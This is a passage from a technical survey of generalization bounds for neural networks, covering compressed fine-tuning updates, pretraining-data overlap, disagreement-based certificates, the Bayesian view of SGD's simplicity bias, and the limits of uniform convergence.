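### How much the pretrained model contributes

All these codes are short because they leave out the pretrained model. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds depend on CLIP already containing a good classifier for the task, and that their analysis "does not, and cannot, address" CLIP's own generalization. The same is true of Qwen3.5-4B, whose weights would take gigabytes to store. Lotfi and colleagues' objection to learned priors applies even more strongly here.

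We can still learn something about the later training from the size of the change. Morris and colleagues raised the accuracy of a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91% by training only 13 numbers, which take 26 bytes. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so 26 bytes would add a penalty of about 10 percentage points. Training 13 numbers on written solutions instead reached only 83%. Their explanation is that a check of right or wrong provides at most one bit per answer, whereas a written solution also contains many details irrelevant to correctness. They also found that larger models need smaller changes.

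An update of 26 bytes can't hold much mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. Zhu and colleagues interpret their bounds as evidence of new capabilities, but the bounds don't establish this. Their SQL task accepted queries only inside particular tags, and their general-knowledge task accepted answers only in a particular format, so some of the improvement may come from following formatting instructions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found such an effect in a Qwen2.5 mathematics model. Much of its apparent gain from reinforcement learning disappeared when the original model was tested without the chat format that had been lowering its score.

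These results support a narrow version of the Occam account's first claim: given a good pretrained model, a short description is enough to specify a useful specialist. The bounds are weaker evidence about ordinary reinforcement learning, because Zhu and colleagues built their students to have short descriptions. The results do not test the account's second claim, which is about Bayesian inference.

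### Overlap with the pretraining data

The bounds also assume that the pretrained model is independent of the new training set. If pretraining included the same problems and answers, the theorem no longer applies. For a base model that had memorized every answer, the file describing the update could be empty. Akinwande and colleagues state this assumption and say they cannot check it, because CLIP's training data is not public. They cite an analysis in which CLIP's developers found that overlap with test datasets had only a small effect.

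Zhu and colleagues do not discuss the issue, although their problems come from public datasets released before Qwen3.5. Results from earlier Qwen models give reason for concern. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a popular test set, and asked them to continue. Qwen3-4B-Base reproduced the rest exactly for 21.8% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems, both rates were zero. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Neither result shows that Qwen3.5-4B had memorized the problems used for the bounds.

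A short update could plausibly bring out memorized answers. Wu and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 mathematics model with random rewards, given regardless of whether its answers were correct, and its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced a steady improvement. An update that helps a model recall its pretraining data could therefore fit in a tiny file and achieve high training accuracy, and the formula would give a high guarantee that might be false.

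If the analyst knew which problems were in the pretraining data, computing the bound without them would restore the guarantee, as with a learned prior. For most pretrained models, nobody outside the developer knows this, so it is safer to compute the bound on problems written after pretraining ended.

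## Tight certificates that do not compress the deployed network

Most of the bounds so far apply to a stand-in for the deployed network, such as a noisy copy, a compressed file or a student trained to have a short code. Two methods from 2026 give guarantees for the deployed network itself without encoding its weights in few bits. They test whether a tight bound needs a short description.

### Errors plus disagreements

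Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, compare the network of interest, f, with a second classifier h, the surrogate. Whenever f gives a wrong answer, either h is wrong too or the two disagree. Therefore

R(f) ≤ R(h) + P( f(x) ≠ h(x) )

Any existing theorem that covers h can bound the first term. The second term involves no labels, so the analyst can estimate it by running both networks on unlabeled inputs not used in training. The exact binomial calculation used for test errors then converts the number of disagreements into an upper bound, which does not depend on the number of weights in f. In a trial on MNIST, one or two thousand unlabeled images were enough, and more improved the bound only slightly.

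The surrogate h has to be accurate as well as simple. If it has a higher error rate than the deployed network f, the two must disagree on at least a fraction R(h) − R(f) of inputs. The bound therefore can't fall below 2R(h) − R(f), and any increase in R(h) raises this minimum by twice as much.

### Three kinds of surrogate

Bazinet and colleagues set out to certify a convolutional network with 0.5% test error on MNIST and a ResNet-18 with 5.8% test error on CIFAR-10. They built surrogates for them in three ways.

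Sample compression applies to a network that can be rebuilt from a small part of the training set. If the training procedure and its random seed are fixed, a network trained on 500 of 43,200 images is determined by which 500 were used. Specifying them takes about 3,900 bits, however many weights the network has. The other 42,700 images serve as test data, and a union bound accounts for all the subsets that the analyst could have chosen. If the network classified all 42,700 correctly, its error bound would be about 6%. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024), by the same three researchers, had extended this theory from right-or-wrong errors to other losses.

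The subsets were chosen in several ways. Pick-To-Learn repeatedly adds examples that the current network handles badly. Coreset methods select a small set of examples that represents the whole. Drawing the subset at random is simplest. Because that choice doesn't depend on the data, it needs no union bound, and the result is an ordinary held-out bound.

For model compression, they trained a network on 20% of the MNIST data or 50% of the CIFAR-10 data, then used SubLoRA to encode a small update learned from the remaining data. For PAC-Bayes, they trained on 20% of the MNIST data or 60% to 70% of the CIFAR-10 data, then added noise to the weights as Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had done. The table gives the resulting error bounds for the original networks at 99% confidence.

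| Surrogate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a random subset | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Trained on a subset from Pick-To-Learn | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| Trained on the best non-random coreset | 21.5% | 81.7% |
| Model compression | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Test error of the original network | 0.5% | 5.8% |

These bounds are far better than the alternatives for unmodified networks. A norm-based bound exceeded 10⁸ percent on MNIST. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Than and Phan, 2025) used a partition of the input space to obtain nonvacuous bounds for unmodified networks with up to 600 million weights. Bazinet and colleagues object that Than and Phan computed the partition from the training set, which the theorem does not seem to allow. When Bazinet and colleagues computed it from separate data, the bounds were 86.6% on MNIST and 90.6% on CIFAR-10,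 close to the error rate of random guessing.

On both datasets, the best surrogate got its guarantee from a plain test. Choosing the subset cleverly made the bound worse, because a harder task needs a larger subset, which takes more bits to specify. Specifying which 5,000 of the 36,000 CIFAR-10 images were chosen adds enough bits to put the bound at 37% even if the network makes no errors on the others. The model-compression surrogates had updates of about 40 bytes for MNIST and 30 for CIFAR-10, but the CIFAR-10 update barely improved the pretrained network, if at all. As with the learned priors of Lotfi and colleagues, nearly all the learning happened before the updates that the bound counts.

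The unlabeled images, 10,800 for MNIST and 9,000 for CIFAR-10, also came from the labeled training sets, with their labels ignored. If the analyst had used those labels to test the original networks directly, the bounds would have been about 0.7% and 6.5% instead of 1.8% and 17.4%. The method is useful when unlabeled data are plentiful and labels are scarce, which was not the case here.

### Review classifiers

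In a larger test, Bazinet and colleagues trained DistilBERT and GPT-2 to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. Each surrogate was a pretrained model with a SubLoRA update of about 2 KB. They trained it partly on the original classifier's predictions on unlabeled reviews, so that the two would agree more often. Because the surrogate then depended on the unlabeled data as well, its code length entered the bound twice, once for its own error and once for its disagreement with the original classifier.

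Performance was measured with the Huber loss, which depends on the distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer and has a maximum of 0.18 in this setting. The original DistilBERT had a test loss of 0.012 and a bound of 0.059, while GPT-2 had a test loss of 0.010 and a bound of 0.152. Both bounds count as nonvacuous because they are below the maximum. But a model that gave every review a 50% chance of being positive would have a loss of 0.08, so the GPT-2 bound does not guarantee that the model is better than guessing. The bounds on the error rate are better, since both are below the 50% error rate of random guessing.

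The rate of disagreement between a compressed model and its original can also bound the difference between their error rates, even when neither error rate is bounded. Compression bounds alone do not bound this difference. For 4-bit versions of both classifiers, the method guaranteed a difference of at most about 2 percentage points.

### Nearest neighbors in the last hidden layer

*Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a surrogate that needs no training of its own. The network's last hidden layer turns each image into a list of numbers, its representation, from which the final layer computes the answer. The surrogate replaces the final layer with a k-nearest-neighbor classifier, which finds the k training images whose representations are closest to the new image's and returns their most common label.

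To test this classifier on fresh images, they used cross-fitting. They split the training set into five parts, or folds, and trained five extra networks, each on four of the folds. The images in the fifth are new to that network and to the nearest-neighbor classifier built on it. For fold j, they measured three rates:

- R̂ⱼ, how often the nearest-neighbor classifier is wrong on the fold
- D̂ⱼ, how often it disagrees with the extra network on the fold
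- Δ̂ⱼ, how often the extra network disagrees with the full network, trained on all the data, on m separate unlabeled images

With high probability, the error of the full network f satisfies

R(f) ≤ kl⁻¹(R̂ⱼ, cⱼ) + kl⁻¹(D̂ⱼ, cⱼ) + kl⁻¹(Δ̂ⱼ, cₘ)

where kl⁻¹ is the KL inversion that Dziugaite and Roy used, applied to each measured rate. The allowances cⱼ and cₘ depend only on the sample sizes, the confidence level and the number of options tried. For 10,000 images they are less than 0.002 nats. Neither a code length nor a KL divergence between distributions over weights appears anywhere.

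| Network trained from scratch | Dataset | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | MNIST | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-10 | 12.3% | 31.9% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 19.4% | 44.6% |
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-100 | 37.1% | 99.3% |

For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the three measured rates were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. Allowances for sampling error raise their sum to roughly 12%. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-100, all three terms were large. The extra networks often disagreed with the full one, so the bound is vacuous even though the transformer classifies nearly two-thirds of new images correctly.

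When the representation comes from a model pretrained on other data and kept frozen, only the first term remains, and the bound covers the nearest-neighbor classifier instead of a network. With features from DINOv2, a family of vision models that learn from images without labels, the error bounds were 1.4% on CIFAR-10 and 23.1% on ImageNet. The ImageNet bound used 40,000 labeled images as neighbors and 10,000 for testing. A version of DINOv2 with 1.1 billion weights had almost the same ImageNet bound as one with 304 million. On CIFAR-10, the bound was 65.8% for a ResNet-18 with random weights and 20.1% for a pretrained one of the same size. Göring and colleagues conclude that the bound measures the quality of the representation and not the number of weights, which is also true of any held-out test.

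They acknowledge that their proof belongs to the tradition of held-out testing. The nearest-neighbor step can only loosen the guarantee for a trained network, because the extra network's own error on the fold is never more than R̂ⱼ + D̂ⱼ. The analyst could measure that error and use it in place of the first two terms, which would lower the bound for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 from 12.4% to about 9%. The separate images were the standard test images, and using their labels to test the full network directly would give about 4.7%. The reason to include the nearest-neighbor classifier is that it might help explain the result.

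### Destroying the class geometry

The proposed explanation is that a trained network places images of the same class close together, so that even a trivial classifier can predict the label. Göring and colleagues tested this by training networks that did not place such images close together. They used networks with six hidden layers on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, and added a penalty to the usual loss. The penalty is the average squared cosine of the angle between the representations of two images of the same class, computed at every hidden layer. It is zero when all such pairs are at right angles. It does not directly constrain the network's predictions, so a large enough network can minimize it and still label every training image correctly.

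This happened with all four activation functions they tried. Training accuracy stayed close to 100%, while test accuracy fell toward the 10% of random guessing and the nearest-neighbor classifier also got worse. They take this as evidence that class geometry causes generalization rather than just accompanying it.

The experiment shows that a network can fit real labels perfectly without generalizing, and that scattering the classes is one way to cause this. But we can't tell from it whether class geometry or simplicity is responsible, because the penalty must have changed both. SVHN has about 73,000 training images, so by the compression bound, a network with no training errors and 90% true error almost certainly has no description shorter than about 30 kB in any code fixed beforehand. Any intervention that ruins generalization but preserves training accuracy therefore also rules out a short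 description. The evidence is thin too, with one run for each activation function and a strong penalty on every hidden layer.

The decomposition is more useful as a diagnosis in a second experiment, which studied double descent in ResNet-18 networks of 16 widths trained on CIFAR-10, some with noisy labels. As width increased, the nearest-neighbor classifier's error fell steadily, while its disagreement with the network peaked near the width at which networks begin to fit the training data perfectly. This suggests that the temporary rise in the network's error comes from the final layer making poor use of a representation that is already good. Compression bounds for image classifiers, by contrast, gave little insight into why wider networks do better.

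The final layer's sensitivity to noise may explain why bounds based on noisy weights are often loose, since a stochastic network has to include that layer. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight of a ResNet-18 reduced its accuracy to 67%, but a nearest-neighbor classifier on the same noisy representation still reached 84%.

### Sparse features in language models

In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) apply a similar idea to text. Their surrogate is the language model with a sparse autoencoder inserted at one layer. The autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of m features. The surrogate can use only a pool of P features, and the penalty depends on the number of possible pools through P ln(em/P) nats, which they call the sparse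 semantic dimension. The bound adds the restricted surrogate's loss, its average difference in loss from the original model, this penalty, and a term for inputs that need features outside the pool.

The theorem assumes that the language model and the autoencoder were fixed before the evaluation text was drawn, that the text sequences are independent, and that one pool covers all but a small share of inputs. Smoothing the predictions keeps the loss bounded. With 70,000 sequences of 32 tokens, the bound was 14.9 bits per token for GPT-2 and 13.6 for Google's Gemma-2B. Guessing uniformly over the vocabulary gives 15.6 and 18.0, respectively.

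The results provide little evidence about sparsity, because the pools contained nearly the whole dictionary (24,390 of 24,576 features for GPT-2). The formula also greatly overestimates the number of such pools. It uses 24,600 nats to specify a pool, but specifying the 186 missing features takes only about 1,100, and using the exact count would lower the GPT-2 bound to about 9.4 bits. But since the model is already fixed, testing it directly on the same text would give a bound less than 0.1 bits above its measured loss. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede that such a test is tighter and defend their bound as a structural explanation, but it explains little when almost every feature is in use.

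### A simple surrogate that agrees

These certificates show that a tight bound doesn't require a short description of the deployed network. Like held-out bounds, they don't depend on how complicated the network is, so their tightness alone doesn't show whether the network has a short description and isn't evidence for or against the Occam account.

A defender of the account could argue that if h has a short description and f gives the same answer on 95% of inputs, then f is simple in the respect that matters for its error, even if its weights are hard to compress. This is a good argument when the surrogate is simple in a code fixed before seeing the data, but most of the surrogates above are not. A network trained on a subset has a short description only given the training set. The nearest-neighbor classifier needs a trained network and tens of thousands of stored images, and the 30-byte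 updates start from a network that had already learned the task.

The networks that Lotfi and colleagues compressed from a random start do qualify, and their implied error rates allow a rough check. On MNIST, their 0.4 KB network misclassifies about 4% of images. A normally trained network with 0.5% error can therefore disagree with it on at most about 4.5%, and the combined bound would be around 16%. The argument succeeds here, since a very short description captures nearly everything the ordinary network does on typical digits. On CIFAR-10, the 1.2 KB network misclassifies about 32% of images, so it must disagree with the ResNet-18 on at least 26%. The combined bound would be at least 84%, barely better than guessing, because the simple surrogate lacks much of the behavior that makes the ResNet-18 a good classifier.

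Language models may offer a better case, since the student models of Qiu and colleagues have short codes and nearly match their teachers' losses. But models with equal losses can still make different predictions, so someone would have to measure how much student and teacher disagree on fresh text. Bazinet and colleagues suggest using the token-level bound to extend their method to text generation, which would make this possible.

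A bound can also credit a network for simplicity without finding one short code for it. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (2026) adds up the prior mass of all the implementations that have the same losses. If 2²⁰ settings of the weights behave identically and have codes of equal length, the penalty falls by 20 bits. The resulting bounds were nonvacuous and tighter than those from compressing the weights losslessly. Unlike a disagreement bound, this one still depends on a prior fixed in advance, so a low value is informative about the function. It measures how much of the prior leads to that behavior, and a Bayesian learner would use the same quantity to choose among functions that fit the data equally well.

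## Whether training resembles Bayesian inference with a simplicity prior

Drawing a network's weights at random, as at the start of training, defines a prior over the functions the network can compute. The prior probability P(f) of a function f is the total probability of all the weight settings that compute it. This prior can be very uneven, because some functions are computed by vastly more weight settings than others.

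To update this prior on a training set S, a Bayesian discards every function that gets a training label wrong and rescales the rest:

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

Here P(S), the marginal likelihood, is the chance that a network with random weights labels the whole training set correctly. One could sample from this posterior by drawing random weights until a network makes no training errors. The Occam account's second claim raises the questions of whether P(f) favors simple functions and whether gradient descent finds each function about as often as this impossibly slow procedure would.

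### A bound from the prior over functions

The posterior is just the prior restricted to functions that fit, so the KL divergence between them is ln(1/P(S)). Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, used this to prove a bound for binary classification. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set and 1 − γ over the draw of a function h from the posterior,

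−ln(1 − R(h)) < ( ln(1/P(S)) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ) ) / (n − 1)

The left side is what KL inversion gives for a classifier with no training errors. A compression bound for a single function f would contain ln(1/P(f)) instead of ln(1/P(S)). Since P(S) sums the probabilities of all functions that fit the training data, the penalty ln(1/P(S)) is never larger.

The quantity ln(1/P(S)) is also the length of the training labels in a code based on random networks. Coin flips would produce the n binary training labels with probability 2^−n, and at that probability the bound is 50%, apart from the small terms. The bound beats random guessing only if random networks produce these labels more often than coin flips do.

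Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, computed an earlier version of the bound, which covers the average error under the posterior. They used 10,000 training images from each of three datasets and merged each dataset's ten classes into two. The last column follows from the bound.

| Dataset | Network | Test error | Bound | Code length per label (bits) |
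|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | convolutional | 2.3% | 13.4% | 0.21 |
| MNIST | fully connected | 3.1% | 16.9% | 0.27 |
| Fashion-MNIST | convolutional | 7.1% | 17.5% | 0.28 |
| Fashion-MNIST | fully connected | 7.0% | 18.8% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional | 32.0% | 48.5% | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | fully connected | 34.1% | 51.8% | 1.05 |

A random convolutional network would label all 10,000 MNIST images correctly with a probability of about 10^−620, compared with about 10^−3010 for coin flips. For CIFAR-10, the convolutional prior does only slightly better than coin flips and the fully connected prior does worse, even though both trained networks classify about two-thirds of new images correctly.

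Prequential coding helps explain how a prior that looks this poor can still lead to a useful classifier. If the sender updates the posterior after every label, then once errors are rare, each new label adds about as many nats to the code length as the current error rate. The total is then roughly the sum of the error rates at every training set size so far, and the bound is roughly their average. The bound therefore includes the mistakes a learner makes while it has few examples. If the error falls in proportion to n^−α, where n is the training set size and α is between 0 and 1, this average is 1/(1 − α) times the final error. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove that the bound stays within a constant factor of the true error in this case, and that the factor is 1/(1 − α) if the error probability varies little enough.

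They tested the bound on 19 architectures and five datasets. The bound rose as they corrupted more labels, and it fell with more data at about the same rate as the test error. When training sets were large enough, it usually ranked the datasets correctly. At a fixed training set size, it also correlated with test error across architectures.

The computed values are only estimates of a bound. The theorem is rigorous only for exact Bayesian sampling, but Valle-Pérez and Louis trained their networks with variants of SGD. They also had to approximate P(S). They replaced the real network with an infinitely wide one with random weights, which is a Gaussian process, meaning that its outputs on any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. They then estimated the probability of the binary labels under this process by expectation propagation, which is a further approximation. As a result, the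 computed bound cannot depend on the network's width or on the optimizer. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) adds that the leading PAC-Bayes bounds for deep networks have only a limited connection to the marginal likelihood, so the success of this bound is little evidence about the others.

### What random networks compute

To see which functions the prior favors, Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network small enough to count its functions, with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, functions. If all were equally likely, even ten billion random draws would almost certainly not produce the same function twice.

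Some functions came up very often. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to 1/(88.7 r), so the most common one accounted for about 1% of draws. All the common functions were simple by the Lempel–Ziv measure, which is based on repeated patterns in the list of a function's 128 outputs. Other measures, such as the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, gave similar results.

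Part of this pattern is mathematically necessary, since anyone who can simulate the random network can use a function's high probability to give it a short description. But a function with a short description could still be extremely rare. The argument also doesn't show that some functions are more probable than others, which the experiment had to establish.

### How often gradient descent finds each function

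Earlier researchers had compared SGD with Bayesian inference over weights. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that SGD with a constant step size moves toward an optimum and then bounces around near it. With suitable settings, the distribution of the weights it visits approximates a Bayesian posterior. In *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), a match requires gradient noise that is constant, equally strong in all directions, and at one particular overall level. These conditions are demanding, but the second claim requires only a match between functions, which is easier to achieve because many weight settings compute the same function.

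Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested directly whether training resembles Bayesian inference. In their main experiment, a fully connected network learned to tell even digits from odd ones in 10,000 MNIST images. They identified each function by its labels for 100 test images, which leaves 2^100, or about 10^30, functions that fit the training set. They trained the network a million times from different random weights, stopping each run when the network first made no training errors, and counted how often each function appeared. Then they drew a million functions from the posterior of the corresponding Gaussian process.

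The average test error was 1.88% for the SGD sample and 1.61% for the Gaussian process sample. The 913 functions that appeared in both made up 97.7% of the SGD sample and 99.96% of the Gaussian process sample. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of each. For the common functions, the two probabilities usually differed by less than a factor of ten. Mingard and colleagues also found strong correlations with other optimizers, with convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, and with a recurrent network that classified film reviews.

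These results depend on several simplifications. Every task was binary, and the test sets had only 50 or 100 examples, because with more examples the same function would rarely appear twice. The Gaussian process represents an infinitely wide network. In the main experiment, both methods used a squared-error loss, treating the labels as numbers to predict. For the more common cross-entropy loss, the researchers again needed expectation propagation, and the match was less close. They could not measure how often SGD finds functions with many test errors, because it never found any.

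The agreement across hundreds of functions is also less surprising than it seems. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so the error rates for single images were enough to predict the probability of a whole pattern of errors. The agreement therefore mostly reflects a match between 100 error rates, most of them close to zero, and two different learning methods might well have high error rates on the same digits.

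However, one of their comparisons shows that a good match isn't automatic. The neural tangent kernel approximates gradient descent with infinitely small steps in an infinitely wide network. Its average error was 1.69%, between those of the other two methods, but the functions it found made up only 65.8% of the SGD sample. The Bayesian posterior predicted the results of SGD better than this theory of gradient descent did. The paper also cites less favorable evidence from Wenzel and colleagues, who found larger differences when they approximated the posterior of finite-width networks instead of using a Gaussian process.

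### Changing the prior

A match between SGD and the posterior would not show that simplicity makes networks generalize. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard and three co-authors tested whether it does by weakening the preference for simple functions. They increased the standard deviation of the random weights in networks with tanh units, whose output levels off for large inputs. With a larger standard deviation, small changes in a network's input can cause large changes in its output, and complex functions become more common.

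They trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs in the seven-input problem and tested them on the other 64. Networks with a standard deviation of 8 did much worse on simple target functions than networks with a standard deviation of 1. Both did poorly on very complex targets. Choosing at random among all the functions that fit the training set gave 50% error, as expected.

Even at the larger standard deviation, the prior strongly favored simplicity, since the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. This wasn't enough, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has prior probability proportional to 2^−K, every level of complexity has about the same total probability. If the prior instead falls only as 2^−0.9K, functions with a complexity of 100 bits have about a thousand times as much total probability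 as functions with a complexity near zero, even though each one is far less likely. A prior therefore has to favor simplicity nearly as strongly as the universal prior does to outweigh the number of complex functions.

This experiment has a weakness, because the standard deviation sets both the prior and the weights from which training starts. Gradient descent might do badly from large weights for reasons unrelated to Bayesian inference. But the researchers also predicted how complex the trained networks' functions would be, using only the prior and the probability that functions of each complexity fit the training data. The predictions matched the main trends for both standard deviations, which makes a purely Bayesian explanation more plausible. Test error also rose with the standard deviation on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the networks used there were too large for the full comparison.

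### Fitting the data without gradients

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang and colleagues (2023) drew random weights until they found networks that fit very small training sets. These networks had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained by SGD. This is the most direct evidence that gradient descent isn't necessary for generalization, but the method is impractical for much larger training sets. If random networks are no better than coin flips, about one in 65,000 fits 16 binary labels, whereas for 10,000 MNIST images the figure was about one in 10^620.

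Peleg and Hein (2024) used the same kind of sampling in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, and their results were less favorable to the second claim. Wider networks generalized better when trained by SGD but not when sampled at random, so Peleg and Hein attributed the benefit of width to SGD. Deeper networks generalized worse in both cases, which points to the architecture. If the width result also holds for larger training sets, the posterior fails to explain the well-known fact that wider networks tend to do better.

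*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) builds on an explanation from Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) for why a random network that fits the data should generalize. Buzaglo and colleagues assumed that some small network, the teacher, could have produced the labels. A large network can contain a copy of the teacher in a huge number of ways, because most of its weights can take any value without affecting the copy.

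Suppose a network has ten layers of 1,000 units, each weight has 16 possible values, including zero, and the teacher has the same depth but only ten units per layer. To copy the teacher, we fix the weights leading into ten units of each layer, with zeros for those from all other units. We also have to ignore the other units at the output. The remaining weights can take any value. This fixes about 10 × 1,000 × 10 = 100,000 of the ten million weights, so a random network contains this copy with probability about 16^−100,000. The marginal likelihood P(S) is at least as large, so ln(1/P(S)) is at most about 277,000 nats. The bound on the error falls below 50% with about 400,000 training examples. Without a small teacher, the same argument would need about 40 million examples.

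If the weights are continuous, an exact copy has probability zero. Madhow and Wang therefore prove that the teacher's function survives small changes to its weights. For a teacher with width w and depth d inside a network with width W and depth D, the error of a random network that fits n examples is at most of order

w d W D / n

apart from logarithmic factors and the dimensions of the inputs and outputs. The result holds for the smallest teacher that works, even though nobody has to know what it is. The random choice has no built-in preference for small networks. It favors functions that small networks can compute only because these have so many copies.

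Their theorem also covers training sets with some wrong labels, which the network must fit. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the guaranteed error is of order Wε for large enough training sets. For a network 1,000 units wide, this bound is informative only if fewer than about one label in a thousand is wrong, even ignoring the factors hidden by "of order". The bounds get worse as the network gets wider, so they don't explain why width helps either.

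In 2025, Dziugaite and Roy returned to the subject with a version of the argument that gives computable bounds. As Bazinet and colleagues describe it, they prune a network to find a smaller, low-risk teacher inside it. The method works only for networks with gated activations and residual connections, which let signals skip layers. Madhow and Wang note that the method also covers networks that don't fit the data exactly, by making weights with a lower loss more probable.

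All these theorems show that a random draw from the posterior generalizes if a small network can explain the data, but they can't show that SGD behaves like such a draw.

### A soft preference for simplicity

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that a network can be flexible enough to represent almost any function and still avoid overfitting, provided that it has a soft preference for simpler functions among those that fit the data. Goldblum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that one broad preference for simplicity can serve many kinds of data. The no free lunch theorem implies that no learner beats another when averaged over all possible target functions, but they reply that real datasets are far from a random sample of these functions. They also found that even language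 models with random weights tend to generate simple sequences.

An experiment in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* supports the idea of a soft preference for simple functions. The researchers discarded every solution above a chosen complexity limit, then raised the limit. For a learner with no preference among functions that fit the data, the error grew steadily as the limit rose. For the network with a standard deviation of 1, the error hardly changed once the limit was above the target's own complexity, which suggests that its preference was strong enough to make the hard limit unnecessary.

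This position does not require SGD to sample from the posterior, because many selection rules other than Bayes' rule would favor simple functions. It does require "simple" to mean roughly the same thing for the network as for the data, and that depends on the description language. The Lempel–Ziv measure, for example, depends on the order of the 128 inputs. Specifying an arbitrary order takes about 716 bits, while listing all of a function's outputs takes only 128, so at this scale a change of language can make any function simple or complex.

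For images, the researchers used a different measure, the critical sample ratio, which is the share of inputs for which some small change would alter the network's answer. It measures how close the data lie to the boundaries between classes. It can be high even for a function with a very short program, such as a fine checkerboard pattern, where nearly every point lies close to a boundary. The evidence from images therefore shows a preference for functions that change slowly between inputs, which is only one kind of simplicity.

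The network's own prior also depends on its design. The scale of the weights made a large difference with tanh units and almost none with ReLU units. The architecture matters too, as Lotfi and colleagues found when they shuffled the pixels of images. The experiments thus support a resemblance between SGD and Bayesian inference with the network's own prior, which favors functions that are simple for that network.

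It is uncertain how far even this resemblance extends, since none of the comparisons between SGD and the posterior involved a large language model. The posterior used here excludes every function with a training error, so it would have to be changed to apply to these models, which don't fit their training text exactly. Qiu and colleagues found short codes for language models, but these codes describe only the functions that particular training runs reached. Testing the second claim would also require knowing how much prior probability those functions have and how often training reaches others that fit equally well.

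"Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor" (2025) similarly aims to explain only why large networks generalize at all, not why some do better than others. According to the paper, SGD probably adds other useful preferences, especially by letting networks learn new features of the data, and much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from such preferences.

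## What bounds cannot do, and which measures track generalization

Explaining why one network generalizes better than another requires a quantity that rises and falls with the generalization gap. After Zhang and colleagues' experiments with random labels, theorists proposed many candidates, mostly norms of the trained weights, and proved bounds that depend on them. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested how two of the leading bounds change as the training set grows.

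In one experiment, five-layer networks were trained on MNIST with a batch size of 1 until each classified 99% of its training images correctly by a wide margin. The test error fell roughly as n^−0.43, where n is the number of training examples. But the weights moved farther from their starting values as n grew, and the bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68. With ten times as much data, the test error falls by more than 60%, while the bounds become at least 4.8 times as large. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

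### A dataset that the trained model gets wrong

Nagarajan and Kolter blamed uniform convergence, the technique behind these bounds. A uniform convergence bound limits the difference between empirical and population risk, in both directions, for every model in a class at once. The natural way to tighten it is to use a smaller class. They took this to the extreme by keeping only the models that training returns. They also allowed discarding a small fraction δ of the possible training sets, along with the models trained on them.

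In their simplest example, the inputs come from a normal distribution centered at zero. The learned model labels every point correctly except the mirror images of its training inputs (−x for each input x), which it mislabels. A new input almost never hits one of these points, so both training and test error are zero. But the model mislabels every example in S′, the dataset of mirror images with their correct labels. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, S′ is just as likely to occur as the real training set S. A uniform convergence bound has to cover this model on S′ too, where its error is 100% even though its test error is zero. The bound can exclude datasets with total probability at most δ, but breaking up every mirror-image pair would mean excluding at least half the probability. If δ is below one half, some training set therefore remains together with its mirror image.

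This learner is artificial, but a linear classifier trained by gradient descent behaves the same way. Each input has a few coordinates that indicate its class and D coordinates of noise, with D much larger than n. The weights start at zero, and one gradient step on each example adds that example's noise to them, with a sign given by its label. With the scaling in the paper, the class coordinates contribute 4 to the classifier's score, where a positive score means a correct answer. A training example's own noise adds about 32 more, while a new example's noise adds zero on average, with a standard deviation of 32√(n/D), or about 1 if D is 1,000 times n. At that ratio, the classifier gets fewer than one new example in 20,000 wrong.

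If we reverse the noise in every training example but keep the class coordinates and labels, the noise contributes −32 and the score is about −28, so the classifier misclassifies every altered example. The altered dataset has the same distribution as the original. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that with enough noise coordinates, the test error is at most ε, while even the tightest uniform convergence bound is at least 1 − ε.

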